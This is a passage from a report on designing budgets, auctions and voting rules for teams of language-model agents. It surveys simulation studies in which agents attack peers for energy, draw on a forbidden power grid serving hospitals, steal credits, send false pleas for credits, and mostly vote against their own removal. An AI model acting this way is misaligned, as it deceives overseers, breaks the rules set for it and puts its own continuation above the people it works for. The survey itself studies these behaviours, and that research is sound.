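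*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) notes that the proof that agents bid honestly in a chain of auctions assumes they consider only the current transaction. If the operator uses current bids to set later price ceilings, an agent may gain by bidding high now, even if it loses the current job.

*COALESCE* (2025) points out that auctions are hard to apply to language-model agents because their results are uncertain. Suppose a job is worth 20. Agent A costs 2 and succeeds 25% of the time, for an expected net gain of 3. Agent B costs 5 and succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected net gain of 11, so the operator should prefer B. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) accounts for both cost and the chance of success, and settles payment only after checking the result.

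An agent has no use for tokens after its run ends. For a role that ends the run, payment gives the agent a reason to bid only if the operator credits it to the agent's final score.

### Contracts, reputation and sanctions

Agents can also pay one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose they sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2. A player who defects against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and a player who cooperates with a defector earns 2 instead of nothing. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

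This contract needs no outside money. It doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, because the payments depend on each player's actions and not just on the total. Someone must therefore be able to see the actions and enforce the payments.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in four social dilemmas, with every agent told to maximise its own points. In the contract condition, each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winner. Under mediation, agents could delegate their choice to a third party that followed a published plan, such as cooperating only if every agent had delegated.

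The table shows the average payoff, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models spread.

| Arrangement | Mixed models | After high scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
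| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selecting high scorers reduced cooperation in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, and it did the same here when agents had no supporting arrangement. With contracts, mediation or repeated play, selection increased cooperation because cooperative agents then earned more.

Agents can do well on average while splitting the gains unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They also warn that agents could use the same arrangements to collude against outsiders.

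Reputation worked poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Shorter histories worked better, so an operator using reputation should try a brief summary before trying a full log.

#### Rewards and punishments

Sanctions let agents reward or punish one another after seeing who contributed. But sanctioning, like contributing, lowers an agent's own payoff, so each agent may wait for someone else to do it.

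In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or to take three away.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens per round, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning models contributed less. On average, o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens, and it gave 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. o1-preview averaged 9.2 and gave 5 or fewer in 51% of cases, though the researchers could afford only one run of it. The researchers gave the agents no goal, so the models were not following an instruction to be selfish.

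People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, including the one the punisher spends. In the single run with o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average but ended each round with 37. They would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

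The models chose which group to join, so the experiment does not show that sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o-mini contributed 14.9 tokens on average even though it joined the group with sanctions only 59% of the time.

### What newer models have changed

Later results confirm that some reasoning models free-ride, but they don't confirm that reasoning separates them from cooperative models. In *CoopEval*, when nothing supported cooperation, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B without reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points, which may explain part of this.

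In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates fell from 50% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's smallest models, though the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48%, and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's models. The comparison is rough because most of the smaller models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per combination. Still, an operator who upgrades a model should test the team's incentives again.

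The models differed much less in auctions, where Affonso found that they bid close to their true values. This is encouraging for the use of second-price auctions, although the values in these games existed only in the prompts.

Newer models also respond more consistently to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a game in which cooperating is always best for the player. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time, while older models had often failed to. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the newer models relied mainly on the partner's behavior and reputation, which the prompt described briefly. Reputation may therefore work better as a short description than as the records that Tewolde and colleagues used.

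The newer models differ most in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Giving up its run is always an agent's last move, so a model that cooperated throughout a long project may still refuse to do it.

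## Setting budgets of tokens, energy and money

A payment changes an agent's behavior only if the agent acts to get it, but a budget constrains the agent regardless. If an agent's run ends when its tokens run out, any tokens it uses to help a teammate are no longer available for its own task.

How much an agent loses by giving away tokens depends on how many it has. Suppose a task will take between 60,000 and 120,000 tokens, with every amount in that range equally likely. An agent with 90,000 tokens has a 50% chance of finishing, and giving away 6,000 lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. An agent with 130,000 can give away 6,000 and lose nothing, because it still has more than the task can take. An agent with 50,000 also loses nothing, because it could not have finished anyway. So when the designer sets an agent's budget, they also determine how much helping reduces that agent's own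 chance of finishing.

### Private or pooled budgets

Suppose five agents have 500,000 tokens between them. Four of their tasks take 80,000 tokens each, but the fifth is harder than expected. The table shows how many tasks the team finishes in two cases. In the second case, the fifth agent also uses tokens three times as fast as the others.

| Budget rule | Fifth task needs 160,000 | Fifth task needs 300,000 |
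|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens each | 4 | 4 |
| One pool of 500,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 85,000 each and a reserve of 75,000 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose five agents each have a private budget of 100,000 tokens. The fifth runs out before finishing its task, while the other four finish with 80,000 unused tokens between them. A shared pool would let the fifth agent use those spare tokens. But if its task needs 300,000 tokens, the pool runs out when each of the other agents has used only about 71,000, and none of the five finishes.

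The pool also creates an expendable role. The fifth agent could save its teammates' four tasks by stopping early, and it would lose nothing because its own task was going to fail. But it would have to realise this in time and be willing to stop. A private budget removes the need for that decision, because the agent has to stop when its own tokens run out. Private budgets also give each agent a reason to be economical, whereas an agent that wastes tokens from a pool shares the shortage with everyone else.

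The reserve does as well as the better of the other two rules in both cases, but only because the designer correctly guessed how many tokens the ordinary tasks would take. If those tasks took 90,000 tokens each, all five agents would need the reserve, and the fifth could no longer get the 75,000 it needs to reach 160,000. The pre-stocked treasury in the lake simulation is a reserve of this general kind.

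### Hard ends and soft limits

Stopping an agent when its token budget runs out caps the operator's bill, but it can waste most of what the operator has already spent. An agent stopped 1,000 tokens short of submitting its answer scores the same as one that never started. Warning the agent when it has just enough tokens left to submit would prevent some of these losses.

An agent can exceed a soft limit, but its score drops as it does. If every extra 10,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.05, an agent that needs another 60,000 loses 0.3. If finishing the task is worth 1, continuing raises the agent's expected score only when its chance of success is above 30%. An agent that ignores its score could continue indefinitely, so the operator still needs a hard limit above the soft one.

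How much each token draws from an agent's budget also affects which agents run out. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents lose energy for every token they generate, and larger models lose more per token. They regain energy by solving jobs, can donate it to one another, and shut down when they have none left. For example, if a job gives 100 units, a small model that uses 40 per attempt and succeeds half the time gains 10 units on average. A large model that uses 120 and succeeds 90% of the time loses 30. The large model runs out first even though it succeeds more often, which suits an operator only if the small model can do all the necessary jobs.

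In that economy, as in the other survival simulations below, an agent that uses up its budget is removed, so none of them shows how agents would behave under a soft limit.

### Transfers and visible balances

Transfers can make up for a bad initial division of tokens. In the example with private budgets, the fifth agent needs another 60,000 tokens to reach 160,000, and three teammates could each give it 20,000. Once they have finished their own tasks, they lose nothing by doing so. Before then, a cautious agent will keep its spare tokens in case its task gets harder. The designer can avoid relying on voluntary transfers by having the software release an agent's leftover tokens when it submits its answer.

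More money does not necessarily change what an agent does. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in charge of a simulated economy and gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to 20 of them at random. After 311 steps, the agents still held 96.7% of the money. An operator who gives an agent more tokens so that it can help others should check whether it uses them for that.

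A transfer system also has to identify which agents are short of tokens. An agent that wants a gift has a reason to understate its balance, while one that wants to avoid an expendable role has a reason to overstate it. The designer should therefore take balances from the software that meters the tokens. It is harder to decide whether teammates should see the balances, because this would help them find an agent in need but also show them which agent has the least to lose.

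### What scarcity did in simulations

#### Sharing and attacking

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures gathering food. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and an agent died when its energy ran out. It could share energy with nearby agents, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

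In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid, so an attack could only postpone the winner's death. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83% of trials.

In another test, closer to an expendable role, Masumori and Ikegami told a single agent to collect treasure within 20 steps. With a safe path, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

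Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most willing to share energy but usually refused to enter the poison, while Claude Sonnet 4 rarely shared but always entered it. A designer who needs an agent to accept one kind of loss should test the agent on that kind of loss. The sample was probably small, however, since all the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition.

#### Taking a forbidden resource

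*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of a model each needed 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery, transfer power to one another or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. The prompt described using the grid as a major ethical violation because the grid supplied hospitals and homes.

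In the scarce version, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive by taking 2.5 each. In the most abundant version, each started with 30 units and needed nothing more. The table shows how many times the four agents together used the grid, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Grid uses when power was abundant | Grid uses when power was scarce | Agents surviving when power was scarce |
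|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

Scarcity increased grid use among the heaviest users, but they already used the grid often when they had more than twice the power they needed. Some agents may have misjudged their needs. In one published log, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units called its power "dangerously low" on turn 5, although it had at most nine turns left and used one unit per turn.

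The Claude agents almost never used the grid, but more than half of them ran out of power. The reported totals imply that they emptied the shared battery, so they must have divided it unevenly. An agent that took the maximum of 5 units in one turn had 2.5 more than it needed, which was the amount a teammate lacked. Yet the Claude agents made no transfers, and no model averaged more than 1.6 transfers per run. Transfers took some effort because both agents had to go to the same table first. A designer who relies on voluntary transfers should make them easy and check that agents use them.

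#### Altruistic and mixed populations

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied ten agents that lived on fish from a shared lake. Their first experiments used simple programmed agents, with 100 runs per condition. The fish stock could regrow by at most 5% of the lake's capacity per round in the harsh version and 15% in the rich version. Altruistic populations, which started with lower limits on their catch, lasted longest in the harsh lake because they overfished less. In the rich lake, mixed populations did best, while altruists could starve by catching too little.

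The results were less clear in the experiments with language models, which had ten runs per condition, each lasting up to 50 rounds. Altruistic groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer in the harsh lake, but groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. Mixed groups were not consistently best in the rich lake, so a designer can't assume that a mixture of selfish and altruistic agents will suit a generous budget.

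Altruism in this study meant fishing with restraint, and a run counted as a collapse as soon as one agent starved. The results therefore cannot show whether a group lasts longer when one member gives up its life for the others.

Gupta and colleagues also tested groups of agents that could see how others had fared but could not vote on a shared rule for fishing. These groups lasted 17.6 rounds on average, compared with 16.2 for groups that could do neither and 27.1 for groups that could only vote. Showing agents who has the most may encourage them to copy whoever is overusing the resource, so a shared spending rule is probably more useful than a public list of balances.

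### Emergence AI's towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, and the roles and rules were the same in all five. The agents' energy fell constantly, and they needed credits to recharge it. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away, beg for them or steal them.

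The table combines the paper's results with crime counts from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account. A false plea is a message in which an agent claimed to need credits when the ledger showed it still had some.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |
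| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |

The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to do what they needed to survive. The threat of running out was not enough to make them earn. Frequent transfers did not guarantee survival either. In the mixed town, agents gave one another 4.4 credits per agent per day, over five times the rate in the Claude town, but seven of the ten died.

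The Claude town had no crimes, but its agents made the most false pleas for credits. The count exaggerates the difference because the same plea sent to five neighbours counted as five. Letting every agent see a rough range for the others' credits did not prevent the deception. A system that allows begging should check each plea against the ledger before transferring any credits.

#### The agent that voted for its own removal

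One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own expulsion. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese article about the experiment, reports that this happened in the mixed town, where Mira ran on Gemini. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

Mira's departure may have helped the town, since Mira and one other Gemini agent committed 91% of the violations the paper itemizes. But the diary entry gives coherence as the reason and mentions no benefit to others. Emergence AI links the vote to a breakdown in governance and in Mira's relationships, and does not report that Mira was short of credits. The case shows that an agent can vote to end its own run, but it is weak evidence that an agent will do so to help its group or because of its budget.

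#### What five runs can show

Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern was consistent, but the published figures come from one run per town, and a single run can produce an outcome that occurs only 5% of the time. Even if all ten agents survived in three runs out of three, the true rate of full survival could plausibly be as low as 37%. One thief or arsonist can affect all ten agents in a town, so they do not count as ten independent tests.

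All five towns had the same budget, so comparing them also cannot isolate the budget's effect. An agent could die by running out of energy or because the others voted it out, so the number of survivors reflects both. The instructions may also have encouraged conflict. One role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, although it also called violence criminal. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations and make no statistical claims about the models.

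### Separating the budget from the survival story

Many of these prompts did more than state a budget. The town's prompt included a warning in capital letters that agents would die at zero energy, and DECIDE-SIM made survival its agents' primary goal. An agent might react to such language even if its budget were ample.

Masumori and Ikegami tested this by adding one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. With the same 20 units of energy, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, according to the paper's table, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. If there were six trials per condition, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the result needs repeating.

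DECIDE-SIM allows a fuller comparison because Mohammadi and Yavari varied both the power supply and the wording for two models. In the added wording, they told agents that using the grid made them feel guilty and that giving or receiving power made them feel satisfied and connected. The table shows average grid uses per run.

| Model and prompt | Abundant power | Scarce power |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, standard prompt | 19.7 | 31.3 |
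| Qwen 2.5 72B, guilt and satisfaction added | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, standard prompt | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, guilt and satisfaction added | 2.7 | 8.5 |

For Gemini, the wording made more difference than the budget. For Qwen, the wording nearly eliminated grid use when power was abundant but cut it by only a third when power was scarce. A designer who tests a prompt only with a generous budget could badly overestimate how well it will work when tokens run short.

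This comparison isolates the effect of scarcity but not of the survival story, because every version included an instruction to survive. *Survival Games*, which simulated two humans and a robot competing for food, also found that cooperative prompts reduced unethical actions and that prompts designed to bypass safeguards increased them. A designer could test the story's effect by giving all agents the same small budget, then telling some that they will die when it runs out and others that their session will close. Repeating both versions with a large budget would show whether the story matters only when tokens are scarce.

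Agents may also doubt that their survival is at stake. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* gave one agent 10,000 tokens and another a million, and asked them to earn money to survive. Both concluded within a few turns that the economy was simulated. An agent's behavior in a survival game may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior when a real token limit is about to end its work.

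### Agents with little budget left

An agent near the end of its budget often has little to lose. In the repair team example at the start of this report, the team gains 0.7 repairs if the agent that sends the request has a 50% chance of finishing, and 1.15 if that agent has so few tokens left that its chance is only 5%.

However, the balance alone doesn't identify the right agent. One with 2,000 tokens left may have a finished repair that it can submit for 500, so it is still very likely to succeed. Another may have no chance of finishing but also too few tokens to send the request and save the printout. The designer should also consider a top-up. If 20,000 tokens from a reserve would restore an agent's 50% chance, losing the agent would mean giving up that chance.

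These calculations make remaining budget sensitive information. A planner can use it to minimize the team's loss, but anyone else seeking a volunteer can use it to find the agent least likely to refuse, even if the benefit is small or goes to outsiders. In the July 2026 incident, recruiters sought agents with little budget left. An orchestrator that sets budgets could even make an agent expendable by giving it too few tokens to finish.

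If agents learn that a low balance gets them chosen, selfish ones may also hoard tokens and use fewer on shared work. To limit these problems, the designer can keep exact balances in the metering software and have it assign expendable roles based on each agent's tokens and chance of finishing. Whoever requests a volunteer then learns which agent will serve, but not the other agents' balances.

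## Letting agents vote on who is removed

A designer can let the agents vote on which of them bears a loss instead of having software choose. Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, tested this in September 2026 with GovSim-SelfGovern, the lake simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* The five agents, all copies of one model, write their laws as short programs. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents, or permanently remove a member.

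### Why the lake cannot feed five

The simulation extends GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In GovSim, five agents could discuss how much to take from a shared resource, but they could not make binding rules. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained the resource for 12 simulated months in 53% of runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario and found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to fish sustainably.

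In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), the agents elected a leader with a plan for the lake. This raised survival time by 129% and welfare by 55%, although each agent still chose its own catch. In Rehm's version, the software enforces any measure the agents pass.

The fish that remain after each round's catch double, up to the lake's capacity:

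fish next round = the smaller of next round's capacity and 2 × (fish now − total catch)

If the lake is full, the agents can catch half the fish and the lake will fill up again. Each agent needs 7 fish per round, so five agents need 35. An agent starves if its catch and savings total less than 7.

| Setting | Capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 35 |
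| Tight | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 at the end | 35 |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 |

In the tight setting, the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage. In the fatal setting, the lake can eventually feed exactly four agents.

Waiting to remove an agent makes the shortage worse. Suppose the lake is full at 56 fish, nobody has savings and all five agents keep catching 7 each. After one round, 21 fish remain and double to 42, which can sustain only three agents. After another round, the lake holds 14 fish and can sustain only one. The group would have had to remove just one agent at the start, but must remove two after one round of overfishing and four after two rounds.

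### From proposal to law

After each round's catch, the agents talk and each can propose one law. The software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and returns any errors, which its proposer has two chances to fix. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately, including the name of anyone it would remove. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal it.

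Rehm ran eight models five times each in every setting, with and without lawmaking. A run counted as "intact" if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Deliberate removals did not count against it, so a run could be intact with only one agent left.

With abundant fish, lawmaking raised intact survival from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) to 75% (30 of 40), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.21). The effect also varied by model. Intact runs rose from zero to four out of five for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4.

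Lawmaking hardly helped when fish were scarce. Intact survival stayed at 5% in the tight setting and rose from zero to 2.5% in the fatal setting, a difference of one run.

### Reasoning, a treasury or a single ruler

Rehm then tried three changes to the fatal setting. In the first, the models used extended reasoning before proposing laws and voting. In the second, the group started with a treasury of 100 units, which it could spend only by passing a law. In the third, one agent could enact laws without a vote. The final column of the table is calculated from the paper's totals.

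| Fatal setting | Intact runs out of 40 | Removal laws passed | Average survivors in runs that reached round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Treasury | 11 | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |
| Single ruler | 6 | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each raised intact survival to 27.5%. Teams with extended reasoning removed agents in all 11 of their intact runs, while teams with the treasury kept all five agents in ten of their 11.

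The treasury was large enough to save everyone. Five agents need 7 more fish per round than the lake can sustain, or 84 over 12 rounds. Yet five of the eight models had no intact runs with the treasury. Mistral Small 4 agents passed a law that topped up poor agents' savings without deducting the money from the treasury. The preview did not reveal the mistake because no agent was poor yet, and the software would cancel every payment later attempted under the law.

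The single ruler enacted every removal law it wrote, but only 15% of runs survived intact. It passed about 3 laws per run, compared with nearly 11 under extended reasoning, and may have done worse because it made fewer laws. The gap of 11 successes to 6 could also be due to chance.

The best arrangement depended on the model. Qwen 3.5 Flash had five intact runs out of five with the treasury and none with extended reasoning.

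### Why voters rejected removal laws

Under majority vote, agents often proposed removing someone. Across all three settings, 17% of proposals were laws whose preview named a victim. Only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

Agents rarely wrote a victim's name into a law. They usually wrote a general rule and learned from the preview whom it would remove. In the fatal setting without extended reasoning, agents voted for a removal law they had written 66% of the time when the preview listed only others, and 19% of the time when it included them.

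Self-interest does not fully explain the rejections. In the fatal setting, 118 laws named victims, and the agents these laws would have spared voted for them only 18% of the time. Most of the laws would probably have failed even if the named agents had lost their votes. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, and some may have deserved to fail because they removed more agents than necessary.

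Only one of the 91 proposed laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. The run became the only intact one in its setting. The law was described as a "fair lottery", but its code favoured agents that had spent the fewest rounds in the game. All five had started together, so they were tied, and their order in the list determined who stayed.

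### Naming the victim and delaying the removal

To test how the ballot affected the vote, Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed when it would remove someone. One version removed someone immediately, and the preview named the victim. The other removed someone only if the stock later fell to 10 fish, so the preview listed no effects. Voters approved the immediate version 8.3% of the time and the deferred version 54.7% of the time.

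The voters had noticed the removal. The deferred law's summary described it, and two-thirds of the voters who saw that summary mentioned it in their reasons. When Rehm showed voters the full program instead, 80% mentioned the removal, and approval of the deferred law fell from 74% to 35%. That was still far above the 4% approval for an immediate removal.

The deferred ballot both delayed the removal and left out the victim's name, so a follow-up test varied the two changes separately. The table shows how often voters approved the removal.

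| Removal | Peer named | Peer not named | Voter named | Voter not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 14.8% | 16.0% | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| Deferred | 50.6% | 56.1% | 15.3% | 53.8% |

Delaying a removal affected approval more overall than naming the agent to be removed. Naming a peer made little difference on average, but naming the voter cut approval of a delayed removal from 54% to 15%.

An agent has good reason to prefer a deferred removal, because it may never happen. In the live games, agents passed 66 removal laws whose preview named no victim, and only 24 of those laws were in runs that later removed someone. A smaller expected loss therefore explains part of the gap between 8% and 55%.

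However, the deferred law in the test would have taken effect too late. If the lake holds 10 fish and only one agent remains, its catch of 7 leaves 3, which double to 6. Without savings, even that agent starves in the next round.

### How a short note changed votes

Rehm also tested a simpler law that removed one named agent. The models voted on it in a single exchange, with no game before or after. Each voter saw one of the three settings, with either no extra note or one of 11 notes placed before the instructions. With no note, agents accepted their own removal in 4% of cases when fish were abundant, 8% in the tight setting and 34% in the fatal one.

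| Note | Peer removal, all settings | Self-removal, all settings | Self-removal, fatal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Rehm says a single sentence swung self-removal from 2.5% to 91%, but each of these notes was a short paragraph. The duty note also included an endorsement of removal and a promise that the group's survival would reward the sacrifice, so Rehm calls its effect an upper bound. The self-interest note included advice to be sceptical of any proposal to remove the voter. Both notes were close to instructions on how to vote.

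The due-process note reduced peer removal by 28 percentage points, while the note about the removed agent's death reduced it by only 10. The due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions, so agents that rejected it may simply have been following the note's rules. The larger reduction therefore does not show that agents care more about procedure than about a peer's survival.

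Agents' answers about ethics did not predict their votes. Under every note, they reported a moral concern on more than 90% of ballots, whether or not they approved the removal.

The votes also had no consequences for the models, because no game followed. In live games in the fatal setting, agents that saw their own name in a removal preview voted for the law only 6% of the time. The comparison with 34% is rough, because many of those laws removed several agents at once. Still, designers should not assume that an agent that accepts its own removal in a hypothetical vote would do so in a live game.

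### Stable disposition or framing?

If some models are reliably self-sacrificing, a designer could choose one and worry less about the ballot. Li and colleagues concluded from their simulated city that models fall into two stable types, "Altruistic Optimizers" (such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and "Adaptive Egoists" (such as o1-mini and o3-mini).

Li and colleagues checked these types with three versions of the prompt. The first did not mention that other residents were also deciding, the second did, and the third also asked agents to consider how others would react to their moves. The table shows the share of moves that helped the city without benefiting the agent, in runs without the city's public message board.

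| Model | Others not mentioned | Others mentioned | Others' reactions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 53.8% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.1% | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gap between the types is large and appears with all three prompts. But o1-mini's label is less certain than it looks in this table. The share of its moves that harmed the city without any loss to the agent fell from 21% with the simplest prompt to zero with the most detailed one. With the most detailed prompt and a message board, 16% of its moves were altruistic.

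The sacrifices in the city were also tiny. In one recorded move, a DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 points of its satisfaction to add 1.4 points to the city's total. An agent that accepts such a trade might still refuse to leave a lake permanently.

Rehm's notes overrode most of the differences between models. In the fatal setting, every model accepted its own removal on at least 70% of ballots with the duty note and on at most 10% with the self-interest note. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never accepted their own removal, while the other six did so 45% of the time on average.

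The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect on how agents vote, even when they aren't told what to value. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a choice between option A, which was always safe, and option B, which was fatal unless about half the voters chose it. When the prompt stated that A was safe, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they chose B in 68.8%. Each option had essentially the same consequences under both wordings, but the second left the models to work out that A was safe, so some may have misunderstood the choice.

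Model families still differed in this test. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to only 35%.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, filled in a suggested choice for each agent and measured how much this raised the probability of that choice. In a game about contributing to a shared goal, the average increase ranged from 15 to 43 percentage points depending on the sentence that introduced the suggestion. With the sentence held constant, the increase ranged from zero for Gemma 4 to 96 points for Llama 3.3 when the suggestion differed from the model's usual choice. They argue that wording matters more than the model, but these figures suggest that the model mattered at least as much.

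Their results do not show a general tendency to follow suggestions either. GPT-5.4 followed them readily when deciding how much to take from a shared resource, but hardly at all when deciding how much to contribute. Llama 3.3 did the reverse.

Two other studies are consistent with both framing and disposition influencing models' behavior. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave away 49% of its money on average when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when the prompt described it as selfish. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that framing changed the size of models' bias toward benevolence but did not remove it.

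On the lake, framing explains more of the vote when a note tells agents what to value. When the ballot doesn't specify what to value, the choice of model can matter more. In Rehm's first replay test, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved all 60 deferred removals, while GPT-5.4 Nano approved one. A designer therefore needs to test the chosen model with the exact ballot the team will use.

Rehm's percentages are weak evidence about other systems. They come from one kind of resource, groups of five agents, and eight mostly small or mid-sized models, with five runs per model in each setting. Each ballot test used a single law. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of an agent's description in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation shifted by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 but by 1 point in another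 model. Rehm did not test different layouts, so a similar change could alter the lake results.

### Choices for a designer

#### Provide a reserve

A reserve can make removal unnecessary. In the fatal setting, it reduced the number of proposed laws that named victims from 118 to 15. Since most models failed to use the treasury well, the software should cover shortfalls automatically instead of waiting for the agents to write a correct law. The designer still has to decide what happens when the reserve runs out.

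#### Set the trigger early

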